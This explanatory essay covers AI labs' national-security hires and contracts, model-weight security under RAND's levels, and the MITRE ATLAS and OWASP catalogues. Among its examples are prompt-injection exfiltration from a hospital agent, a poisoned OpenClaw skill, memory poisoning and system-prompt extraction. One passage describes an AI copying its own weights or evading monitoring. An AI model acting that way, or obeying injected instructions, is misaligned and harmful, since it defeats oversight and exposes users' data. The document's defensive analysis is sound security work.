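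Officially, Nakasone's job on OpenAI's board is to reduce risk, although much of it means protecting OpenAI's own property. The announcement doesn't mention sales to the military, but directors oversee the whole business, including defence work. Later in 2024, OpenAI partnered with the weapons maker Anduril to counter drones (Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*). Nakasone was still on the board in November 2026, according to Constantin (2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

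After OpenAI appointed former NSA head Paul Nakasone to its board, Edward Snowden, who leaked the NSA's surveillance secrets in 2013, told people never to trust the company again. Roytburg (2024), in *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI’s decision to put a former NSA director*, quoted him saying there was "only one reason" to make such an appointment. DailyAI, in *OpenAI appoints former NSA head Paul Nakasone to its board* (2024), raised the more specific concern that Nakasone had defended Section 702, a law that lets the NSA collect foreigners' communications with the help of US technology companies. The agency also picks up, without a warrant, messages from Americans in contact with those foreigners.

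Snowden gave no evidence that Nakasone would pass on users' data, and OpenAI's announcement gives another reason for hiring him, which is that attacks on its systems are becoming more sophisticated. The worry about his judgement is harder to dismiss, because a director who considers Section 702 sensible may accept a government request that privacy advocates would want the company to fight.

### Anthropic's advisory council

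Anthropic announced its National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council on 27 August 2025. Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors* lists 11 members, including a former deputy director of the CIA, a former acting defence secretary, and Dave Luber, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA. Two members had run the agency that looks after US nuclear weapons, Gordon-Hagerty under Donald Trump and Jill Hruby under Joe Biden. Two others sat on the US-China commission that had called for a Manhattan Project.

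The council's stated job is mostly to help the United States and its close allies keep "enduring technological advantages" and to find uses for Anthropic's models in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and scientific research. It is also meant to support standards for responsible use in national security, which could reduce risk, but the announcement gives it no power to veto a product or contract. One member, Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, does have a role in governance. He also belongs to the trust that, according to Anthropic, selects members of the company's board.

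Anthropic already had a defence business when it formed the council. New India Abroad's *Anthropic forms national security advisory council to guide AI use in government* notes that the company had signed a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon the month before. It also sold special versions of its model, which refuse less often when handling classified material, according to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* interpreted the council as a way to secure the company's place in a lucrative market. Some members had other interests in that market. Patrick Shanahan, the former acting defence secretary, sat on the board of the defence contractor Leidos, and the former senator Roy Blunt sat on the board of the cyber company Nightwing.

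Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, answering the charge that it simply serves the Pentagon. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the chief executive made the full argument from state adversaries, calling it existentially important to defend democracies with AI and defeat autocratic adversaries. But he refused two uses. He objected to mass surveillance of Americans on principle, and to fully autonomous weapons because current models were not reliable enough.

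The Trump administration then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a term that, by Amodei's account, the government had previously kept for US adversaries. The Pentagon was in effect treating an American AI company as a potential attacker. In August 2026 a California judge ruled that one such designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A month later an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a second designation, made under a different rule. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter its model to stop it from doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

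### OpenAI's Pentagon contract and the surveillance objection

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the day after Amodei's statement. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company also forbids mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. It lists three safeguards: OpenAI runs the models in the cloud with its own filters, its security-cleared staff stay involved, and it can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause saying nobody shall "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance, and another covering personal data bought from commercial brokers. It also said the NSA, Nakasone's old agency, could not use its services without a new agreement.

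The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) objected that OpenAI had published only extracts of the contract. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the contract contained the ban on NSA use, and said that the Pentagon might not count building files on citizens from existing databases as "surveillance". Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but others agreed with him. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, said that only releasing the contract could settle the matter.

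Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* reports that Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, responded that the agreement did not permit bulk analysis of Americans' data. Katrina Mulligan, who runs the company's national security partnerships, said the Pentagon had no legal authority for such work. The Intercept pointed to a declassified intelligence report that described the Defense Department collecting commercially available data. Mulligan declined to publish the contract language. In March the Office of Senator Warner (2026) released a letter asking AI companies whether anyone had trained or tested their models for bulk surveillance of Americans.

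The cloud arrangement is OpenAI's best answer because a company that runs the model itself can in principle see and block misuse. Outsiders cannot judge how well this works in a classified system, and OpenAI has not explained how a few engineers would oversee a department with more than two million service members.

### Dan Driscoll's move from the Army

Dan Driscoll left his post as Secretary of the Army in September 2026 and joined OpenAI two months later as senior counselor for national security modernization. OpenAI said on 2 November that he would advise on how AI can strengthen national and cyber security, particularly among US allies, and help its teams understand what security institutions need. His job is mainly to help supply AI to those institutions. Part of it may reduce harm from hackers. *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role* (Constantin, 2026)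 reports that the appointment builds on Daybreak, a cyber defence programme that OpenAI has opened to Ukraine and offered to American utilities. But the announcement does not give Driscoll a say in whether a model is safe to release.

Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, told Rogelberg that the hire continued OpenAI's practice of recruiting senior officials to strengthen its business with government, and that it could raise conflict-of-interest concerns. At the Army, Driscoll had pushed for commercial software in place of custom-built systems, a policy that helps companies like OpenAI. OpenAI says the job is to help allies use AI responsibly, and Driscoll said he was joining to help "the people who keep us safe". US law generally bars former senior officials from lobbying their old department for at least a year, but they can still advise a new employer behind the scenes on how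 that department works.

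## Recruiting security specialists to protect model weights

If state adversaries might steal AI systems, somebody has to protect those systems, but in 2019 few people with the necessary skills worked on AI risk. That year, in *Information security careers for GCR reduction*, Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser asked people who already worried about global catastrophic risk (GCR) to consider retraining in security. Both worked at Open Philanthropy, which had recently funded the launch of CSET, but they did not write on Open Philanthropy's behalf.

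### How theft could raise the risk

Zabel and Muehlhauser expected leading AI projects to attract increasingly sophisticated cyberattacks, some by states. If an attack succeeded, a malicious or careless thief might be the first to use a very powerful system. Theft could also intensify a race between developers, who would then leave too little time for alignment research and testing before deploying their systems.

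A lab that is a year ahead of its nearest rival can spend six months testing a new model and still be ahead. But if the rival copies the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, the lead disappears and the lab may decide to release at once. Fear of theft can also lead a lab to rush. Zabel and Muehlhauser pointed out that managers who trust their security will be more willing to spend time on safety checks, because they don't expect the model to be stolen in the meantime.

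This argument depends on the lab being more careful than the thief, since good security would protect a reckless lab just as well. Zabel and Muehlhauser hoped that a security specialist inside a leading project would also press it to take accidents seriously. They also thought the same skills could help research, such as work on cryptographic methods that would let rival companies or states prove to each other how they were using their computers.

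### Why practitioners stayed away

Open Philanthropy had started looking for a full-time security expert in February 2018, and more than a year later it had not found one. The expert was to work out which defences were feasible and likely to deter attackers, help the organisations Open Philanthropy funded to adopt them, and build up a field of specialists concerned with catastrophic risk.

Senior practitioners repeatedly told Zabel and Muehlhauser that demand for security specialists exceeded supply. A talented specialist could run a large team at a technology company, doing work that peers elsewhere would recognise, for a salary of six or seven figures. Open Philanthropy was offering an unusual job with no standard title and little prestige in the profession. It was also cautious about hiring, because its staff knew too little about security to judge candidates easily, hesitated to show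 an outsider where their grantees were vulnerable, and worried that grantees would feel obliged to work with whomever their funder chose.

One reader commented that hiring security consultants, at $200 an hour or more, had been no harder than other hiring. The reply was that Open Philanthropy needed someone closer to a security officer, who could plan for targeted attacks by states and design partly custom defences. So routine security advice was available to anyone who could pay, and the shortage was mainly of senior people willing to take on an unusual problem.

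Zabel and Muehlhauser therefore turned to people who already cared about the problem. They suggested training on a top team at Google or another large technology company, or perhaps at the NSA or its British counterpart, GCHQ. Anyone who failed to find a job in AI risk would still have a well-paid profession. At least one reader wrote that the post had led them to apply for a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google.

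### The forecasts and the jobs in 2026

Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated that organisations working on catastrophic risk could use about 3 to 15 security experts in 2019, mostly in AI. They thought it more likely than not that demand would exceed 25 within ten years, and plausible that it would exceed 75 if AI projects grew and the attacks on them became much more intense and sophisticated.

The best available count comes from Revelio Labs, which tracks companies' workforces. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports figures that Reuters compiled from Revelio's data. Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026. Together, the two companies made 87 hires, with more than two years of the forecast remaining. The chipmaker Nvidia hired another 16 in 2026.

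These figures don't measure exactly what Zabel and Muehlhauser forecast. Some of the people hired may have left, and the companies would have hired some of them to guard trade secrets even if nobody worried about catastrophe. But a count of counterintelligence staff probably misses many of the engineers who protect model weights, as well as specialists at non-profits. The forecast of more than 25 is probably correct. Whether demand has passed 75 depends on whether a job protecting a company's secrets counts as work on catastrophic risk.

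### From training the worried to hiring the experienced

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers that do good, made the same appeal in April 2023. *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* gives much the same reasons as the 2019 post: even a careful developer's invention could end up with somebody reckless, and people at AI labs often said that security jobs were important but hard to fill. As reassurance about the personal risk, it also cites a US government projection that employment of information security analysts would grow by 35% between 2021 and 2031.

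80,000 Hours has since changed its advice about who should apply. Zabel and Muehlhauser wanted people who understood AI risk to learn security. *AI security*, the organisation's current career review, tells experienced security professionals to apply immediately, because they can pick up the AI knowledge they need far faster than an AI specialist can learn security. It reports the worst shortages in infrastructure security, hardware, and verification, which means checking that companies and governments keep to agreements about AI.

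The review also gives much more attention to another possible attacker, the AI system itself. A system with goals its makers did not intend might try to copy its own weights to another computer or evade the software that monitors it. Controls that stop an employee from taking the weights may also stop the model, so weight security is relevant to preventing accidents as well as misuse. But a model may have wider access than any single employee and act faster than people can respond, so tools built to monitor staff could miss it.

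### Whether more specialists are the answer

As security drew more attention, a mentor of people entering the field objected that too many of them wanted to retrain as security specialists. The mentor argued that security depends mostly on the people who build and run the systems, and that one security specialist working with a capable IT team will usually protect an organisation better than several specialists with nobody else to run the computers. AI risk organisations also need people to run the cloud computers on which they test models, so the mentor thought that people already on that career path should usually stay on it.

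The advice to hire competent administrators rather than security specialists is good for a small research group, whose most likely problem is a badly configured server. It is less persuasive for a company whose model weights a foreign intelligence agency wants to steal, because those administrators may never have faced such an attacker. The specialists such a company hires will still depend on engineers who can build what they recommend.

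In 2026, a trainer who had worked in machine learning, cybersecurity and national security argued that most of the world's roughly five million security professionals have a different threat model from AI safety researchers. When asked about AI security, they talk about using AI in their own defences, securing their employer's AI products, or avoiding privacy breaches and fines. They seldom mention loss of control over AI, mainly because nobody pays them to work on it. Many are also tired of AI after a decade of vendors overselling it.

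The proposed remedy is to reach practitioners at their own conferences, in terms they already use, and to use regulation. A legal duty to assess AI risks gives a company a reason to pay for training, and some of the people it trains may later work on larger dangers. The evidence comes from one trainer, whose students had often paid to learn about the subject, so it may exaggerate how readily others would change their minds, though 80,000 Hours agrees that many AI security jobs amount to conventional cybersecurity with AI tools.

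The difference in threat models matters less for protecting weights than elsewhere, since the company and the public both want to prevent theft. But they may disagree about how much to spend. A company that would lose $1 billion from a theft has no commercial reason to spend $2 billion preventing it, even if the public would lose far more.

### RAND's five security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) proposed a common scale for how much security a company has and how much it needs. The IARPA veteran Jeff Alstott and his co-authors interviewed 32 experts, among them eight senior security staff from leading AI companies, six government security specialists and two experts on insider threats.

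The report concentrates on weights because they are the product of everything expensive that goes into a model. Training GPT-4 reportedly took $78 million of computing, but running it cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the pieces of words a model processes. A thief who copies the weights pays only the running cost and can use the model without its maker's restrictions or monitoring. Weights are also easier to guard than a model's design, which an engineer can memorize. A leading model's weights fill terabytes of storage, and most staff can do their work without being able to copy them.

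RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind the operation, with each class able to do everything the weaker ones can. It matched each class with the level of security needed to withstand it. The table applies these levels to an imagined lab with 300 employees, whose best model runs in a rented data centre and serves customers over the internet.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to withstand | What the lab might face |
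|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | A student tries a few common passwords on the staff login page |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | A lone criminal searches for companies with outdated software, and moves on if the lab has updated its own |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | An angry engineer tries to copy the weights before resigning |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | A foreign agency targets the lab along with many other companies |
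| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The agency puts its best teams on the lab for years, and works through its suppliers, staff and buildings |

To decide what each level requires, RAND first listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups that include stolen credentials, attacks through suppliers, physical access and the recruitment of staff. The experts then rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method would be for each class of attacker against an average technology company with only basic defences. A defence against a method belongs in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for it. For example, the experts judged eight methods infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for states. A lab would therefore need to defend against those eight to withstand a state, but not to reach level 3.

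At level 3, a lab could let staff use the model only through an interface that resists copying, so an angry engineer could send the model questions but not download it. That would help less against an agency that had tampered with the lab's hardware before delivery. At level 5, the lab would want to isolate the weights from the internet, but it earns its money by serving customers online. RAND calls this need for constant online access a difficult constraint on how far a company can isolate a model.

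The scores describe a single operation, so a lab that attracts many attackers needs better defences than one score suggests. For example, if ten groups each made one independent attempt with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

RAND's security levels for weaker attackers have firmer support than those for states. Its experts largely agreed about digital break-ins and about what amateurs and criminals can do, but they disagreed much more about physical access, suppliers, human spying and the abilities of state agencies. RAND warned that its estimates might be too low, because agencies keep most of their best operations secret and can reuse tools they have already paid for. It also assumed that the thief is foreign, and a lab would be much harder to protect if its own government were willing to break in.

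### What companies have promised

In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied the safety measures it would take, including security, to its models' capabilities. OpenAI published a similar policy in December. A company that says its weights are "secure" could mean secure against a burglar or against a foreign intelligence service, and outsiders can use RAND's security levels to ask which it means. In 2026, six AI companies and President Trump signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

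Level 5 is still a goal. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) adapts a US government catalogue of security controls to AI data centres, with the aim of reaching that level by 2028 or 2029. Its first version has 43 controls and focuses on buildings, hardware and staff because companies have to plan those years ahead.

Some security gaps are much more ordinary. In *Security*, a talk published by the research non-profit FAR.AI, the speaker said researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, though the speaker expected companies to confine weights increasingly to data centres. In 2026, the security firm Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software, although Anthropic said no weights were exposed.

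Outsiders also need a way to check whether a company keeps its promises and to act if it doesn't. In a separate report, RAND studied how regulators enforce security in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries. It found that a working system needs capable institutions, clear requirements, checks on compliance, and enforcement. The 2026 accord provides for audits, but it is weakest on enforcement because it is voluntary.

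### Former intelligence officers and insider risk

RAND's experts agreed that insiders were a serious danger, and AI companies have since hired people who know how spies recruit insiders. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI has hired staff from the CIA. In August 2025, OpenAI appointed Aristedes Mahairas as global head of corporate security after he had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" roles that involve monitoring its own staff. These recruits are employees, unlike Paul Nakasone, who sits on OpenAI's board, or the members of Anthropic's advisory council.

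The new staff deal with people and buildings as much as with computers. OpenAI has put turnstiles and tented areas in its offices and separated visitor meeting rooms from private ones. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the Superintelligence Lab's building. Anthropic told investors before its stock market listing that it expected people to keep applying for jobs under false identities, and that states or competitors might pressure employees after they joined.

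Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, said that spies rarely begin by asking for secrets. According to Ma, he described approaches that start at a conference, through a business introduction or on a dating app. Warning signs include a relationship that moves unusually fast and repeated questions about sensitive work. A firewall cannot detect these signs, so companies need people who can recognize them and whom staff trust enough to confide in. But if companies monitor employees, those who feel watched may hesitate to raise concerns about safety.

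Most of these counterintelligence jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security firm, said demand exceeds the supply of people with relevant experience. The same shortage thwarted Open Philanthropy in 2018, but AI companies can now afford these salaries.

Companies may also be making up for limited government help. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. The New York Times found in December that spies were targeting leading AI companies more often and more aggressively. According to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), the newspaper also reported that the Trump administration had disbanded a strike force against technology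 theft. The newspaper named Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors as threats alongside China.

### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a conference room television. The company added a camera to the room, which filmed one of its engineers entering and checking behind the television, according to the criminal complaint described in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Earlier footage had shown the engineer near the room, which he or she was not authorized to use, about six times. The complaint also says the engineer had searched an office tool for details of buildings and meeting rooms, and had left another recorder in an unattended bag.

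OpenAI said it used its own models to identify the device and where it came from. It dismissed the engineer and called in the FBI, which made an arrest on 9 October. Prosecutors charged the engineer with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, and the engineer first appeared in court on 13 October. The Justice Department alleged that the engineer had been in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, but the complaint contains no explanation of what the recordings were for.

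OpenAI saw no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The case supports the concern about insiders but doesn't show that anyone came close to stealing a model. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* describes earlier charges against a Google employee accused of stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working for two Chinese companies.

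A recorder in a meeting room could capture valuable ideas even if the model's weights are locked in a data centre. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the five levels to the ideas behind a model, such as a better way to train it, and finds that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can give some of them away. In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026), researchers say that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access. Those controls are harder to apply to ideas than to files, because researchers have to discuss their work to make progress.

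## MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP Top 10 for language models

Most security teams first worked with AI when their employer bought or built something that used it, such as a spam filter or a customer service chatbot. Two public catalogues helped them work out how an attacker might abuse these systems. ATLAS, from the research non-profit MITRE, records the methods people use to attack AI systems. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks the most serious security risks in software that relies on large language models (LLMs). OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit whose volunteers also publish a well-known list of website flaws.

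### From ATT&CK to the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, a table of attackers' behaviour that it released in 2015. Each column is a tactic, which is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, and the entries below it are techniques for achieving that goal. If a gang gets a nurse's password through a fake login page and then copies patient records, the first step is phishing, a technique for the tactic of initial access, and the second falls under the tactic of exfiltration. A hospital's security team can use the table to check which techniques it would notice. In 2020, Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* cited a survey by the University of California, Berkeley and the security firm McAfee, in which more than 80% of companies used ATT&CK.

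In October 2020, Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations released a similar table for machine learning, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. The partners included IBM, Nvidia, Airbus and the universities of Toronto and Cardiff. Microsoft said it had copied ATT&CK's layout so that security analysts would not have to learn a new framework, and that it considered protecting machine learning a job for information security. Of the 42 contributors named in MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* (2020), 20 were from Microsoft, including Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and Hyrum Anderson. Anderson had earlier co-written the Malicious Use of AI report while at Endgame.

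Before the launch, Microsoft had surveyed 28 organisations, from small businesses to Fortune 500 companies and governments. Twenty-five said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems, and security analysts generally regarded attacks on such systems as a problem for the future. Eidson's *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft* later reported the result as 89% of organisations without giving the sample size. If Microsoft had picked the 28 at random, the true share would probably lie between about 72% and 98%. Microsoft did not explain how it picked them, but such a large majority is hard to dismiss.

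The matrix drew on attacks that had worked against real products. In 2016, Twitter users coordinated to make Microsoft's chatbot Tay post offensive messages within a day of its release. In 2019, two researchers used the responses of Proofpoint's email filter to build a copy of it, on which an attacker could test messages until one got through. From cases like this, Microsoft concluded that attackers often steal a model to evade it. RAND studied a different threat, in which the attacker's goal is to obtain the weights themselves.

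Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief futurist, supported the project but thought people often overstated the risks of AI. In an interview with MITRE, he repeated a saying from the power industry that squirrels are the electric grid's most dangerous adversaries.

### How ATLAS records an attack

Suppose a hospital gives an AI agent access to its email and patient records so that it can answer routine enquiries. An attacker sends an email with instructions for the agent hidden in it. The agent cannot reliably distinguish text it should read from orders it should follow, so it emails some records to the attacker. This is prompt injection, and ATLAS would describe the last step as follows:

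- The tactic is exfiltration, because the attacker wants to get data out.
- The technique is "exfiltration via AI agent tool invocation", which means getting the agent to send the data with a tool it already has, in this case email.
- The mitigations include having a person approve the agent's actions and restricting which tools it can use when it handles untrusted text.
- The case studies describe, step by step, earlier attacks in which somebody used the technique.
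- The maturity grade is "realized", the highest of three.

MITRE introduced the grades in September 2025. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a test on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. A team with little time can therefore start with attacks that have already happened. But a single incident is enough for a technique to be graded "realized", so the grade does not measure how common an attack is or how much damage it does.

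ATLAS case studies can describe exercises as well as crimes. One that PromptRiskDB republishes is labelled as an exercise. It names the researcher and the target, and links each of its ten steps to a technique.

MITRE named the matrix ATLAS in 2021, when McAfee, Palo Alto Networks, Citadel AI and others joined. At the launch of the ATLAS website that June, MITRE (2021) counted 16 tactics, 14 of them from ATT&CK, along with 30 techniques and 13 case studies. Version 5.0.0, in September 2025, had 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 narrower sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. Its additions were mainly about AI agents and include planting false information in an agent's memory and finding passwords in its settings. MITRE developed them with Zenity, which sells security for agents.

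The catalogue has grown quickly since. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 16 tactics and 84 techniques in the November 2025 version. MITRE numbers its case studies from zero and had reached number 51 by February 2026. That suggests about 52 cases, up from 33 five months earlier.

*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes the project behind much of this growth. In a phase that ended with the April 2026 updates, sixteen companies, five of them banks, helped MITRE develop or revise more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. The September count may already include some of these. MITRE now releases a new version of ATLAS every month. Cunningham, who manages research at the MITRE centre that ran the project, used to be an operator in the NSA's hacking unit.

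### How OWASP's volunteers rank risks

Steve Wilson, now chief AI and product officer at the security company Exabeam, founded the OWASP list in 2023. Hundreds of practitioners contribute to it and vote on which risks matter most. The 2025 edition of *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* added two categories. One was system prompt leakage, in which a user extracts the hidden instructions a developer has given the model. The other covered weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the numerical form in which many applications store documents so that a model can look up relevant passages. If a hospital stored its patients' letters this way without proper access checks, one patient's question might bring up another patient's letter.

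Until 2026, the ranking was based on practitioners' judgement. For the August 2026 edition, the project also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Wilson told ReversingLabs that this was the first time the project had enough data to influence its decisions. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

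| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Text that the model reads changes its behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | The application reveals private or confidential data |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom than its job requires |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | A model, dataset or add-on from outside is faulty or hostile |
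| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Somebody tampers with the model or its training data |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | An attacker overloads the service or runs up a huge computing bill |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | A person or program acts on a convincing but false answer |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7, as system prompt leakage | Users extract instructions or other material the developer meant to hide |
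| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | The document store gives the model tampered text or reveals the wrong files |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Another program trusts the model's output without checking it |

An invented example shows how much the weighting matters. Suppose prompt injection scores 100 out of 100 in the vote and 10 in the incident records, while misinformation scores 30 in the vote and 90 in the records. Prompt injection's combined score is then 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 10 = 77.5, and misinformation's is 45. On incidents alone, misinformation would lead by 90 to 10. The actual vote and records differed in the same direction. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the records, whereas prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone.

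OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to companies' efforts to prevent it, which keep successful attacks out of public databases (Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). This is plausible, but the count would also be low if practitioners overestimated the risk. Comparing companies that defend against prompt injection with similar companies that do not would help settle the question. The choice of databases may also matter, because a vulnerability database records flaws in particular products and would seldom include a chatbot's false answer, while a database of AI harms might include many.

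OWASP does not expect anyone to eliminate prompt injection. It advises developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to design the rest of the system so that a fooled model can do little damage. For the hospital, this could mean letting the agent draft replies but requiring approval before it sends patient records outside. The advice resembles the deeper kind of security mindset that Yudkowsky wanted, which removes an assumption instead of adding another filter.

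### The separate list for agents

OWASP published a second list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), in December 2025 because agents can act as well as write. Several of its risks also appear in the older list in another form. For example, "agent goal hijack" is prompt injection that redirects an agent to serve the attacker's purpose. According to the 2026 edition of the older list, that list covers a model that is one component of an application, while the agent list covers a model that uses tools, remembers earlier sessions and triggers further events.

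Memory is one thing that makes agents different. An attacker might email the hospital's agent to say that a certain outside address belongs to a visiting consultant. If the agent stores this as a fact, it may send records to that address weeks later. Other entries concern groups of agents, where an attacker can forge messages between agents or one agent's mistake can spread to the rest. Another entry covers agents whose confident explanations persuade a human supervisor to approve something harmful, which is a weakness in the human approval that ATLAS recommends as a safeguard against exfiltration.

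### OpenClaw in both schemes

OpenClaw, formerly ClawdBot, is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps. It can read files, use passwords and run programs without constant supervision. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four incidents from the previous two weeks, all the work of security researchers:

- One researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. They exposed passwords for connected services, and the researcher could take over an agent by chatting with it.
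- Researchers published a "skill", an add-on for OpenClaw, with a malicious instruction hidden inside.
- Another researcher found that a single click on a crafted link could give an attacker control of the user's computer.
- A team at the security firm HiddenLayer made a web page whose hidden text got the agent to accept further commands from a remote server.

The researchers put the poisoned skill on ClawdHub, a site where developers share skills, and exploited flaws in the site's interface to make the skill look trustworthy. Its recorded downloads passed 4,000 within an hour. The table matches each step of the attack to a technique in MITRE's report and an entry on OWASP's agent list.

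| Step | ATLAS technique | OWASP agent risk |
|---|---|---|
| A user installs the skill from ClawdHub | AI supply chain compromise | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| The agent reads the hidden instruction and follows it | LLM prompt injection | Agent goal hijack |
| The agent runs the attacker's code on the user's computer | AI agent tool invocation | Unexpected code execution |
| The attacker could then collect the user's passwords | AI agent tool credential harvesting | Identity and privilege abuse |
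| The attacker could also copy the user's files | Exfiltration via AI agent tool | Tool misuse |

The ATLAS version is more useful to an analyst who has to detect or interrupt an attack, because it puts the steps in order and MITRE lists defences for most of them, such as limiting a skill's permissions. MITRE also compared the four incidents to find techniques that attackers use repeatedly. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) calls these "chokepoint" techniques, and blocking one interferes with several attacks at once. They include prompt injection and changing the agent's own settings.

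OWASP's categories are more useful to the developer because they point to a design decision that made the damage possible, which was to run every skill with all the agent's privileges. This appears on the older OWASP list as excessive agency. But the categories overlap, so one analyst might file the poisoned skill under supply chain and another under goal hijack. The overlap matters more now that OWASP uses incident counts in its ranking.

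For three techniques, including escape from the agent's restricted environment onto the host computer, MITRE's report lists defences as "Still Under Investigation". The report describes seven techniques as new and unique to OpenClaw, but it also says that people had demonstrated or used all the techniques elsewhere. These claims can hardly both be true as written. The one-click attack relied on an ordinary, repairable flaw listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities. The poisoned skill, however, mostly used features that worked as designed.

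### Harm done with AI

Suppose a fraudster uses a chatbot to write a convincing email to a company's finance director. Unless the fraudster first had to jailbreak the chatbot, nobody has attacked an AI system, so little in ATLAS applies. The director's security team would find phishing in ATT&CK, but the entry would not help them determine whether AI made the attack cheaper or more effective. AI's potential to improve attacks in these ways was the main concern of the Malicious Use of AI report, and the two AI catalogues mostly leave it out.

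Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) tested how well ATT&CK fits such cases. The company matched ATT&CK techniques to what users did on 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) concluded in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that the results challenge the common practice of judging attackers by their technical sophistication or the number of techniques they use. One likely reason is that a model can supply techniques its user never learned. The sample covers only some of the people Anthropic caught, and the most careful attackers may be missing from it.

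According to the news site HODL FM, Anthropic also discussed changing ATT&CK with MITRE to cover AI systems that make decisions on their own during an attack. Version 20 of ATT&CK came out on 13 October 2026. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), it added techniques for attacks on AI and attacks that use AI, and a record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026) lists prompt injection and data theft through AI agents among the additions. ATT&CK now overlaps with ATLAS, and a team that wants to track criminals' use of AI will probably find more in ATT&CK.

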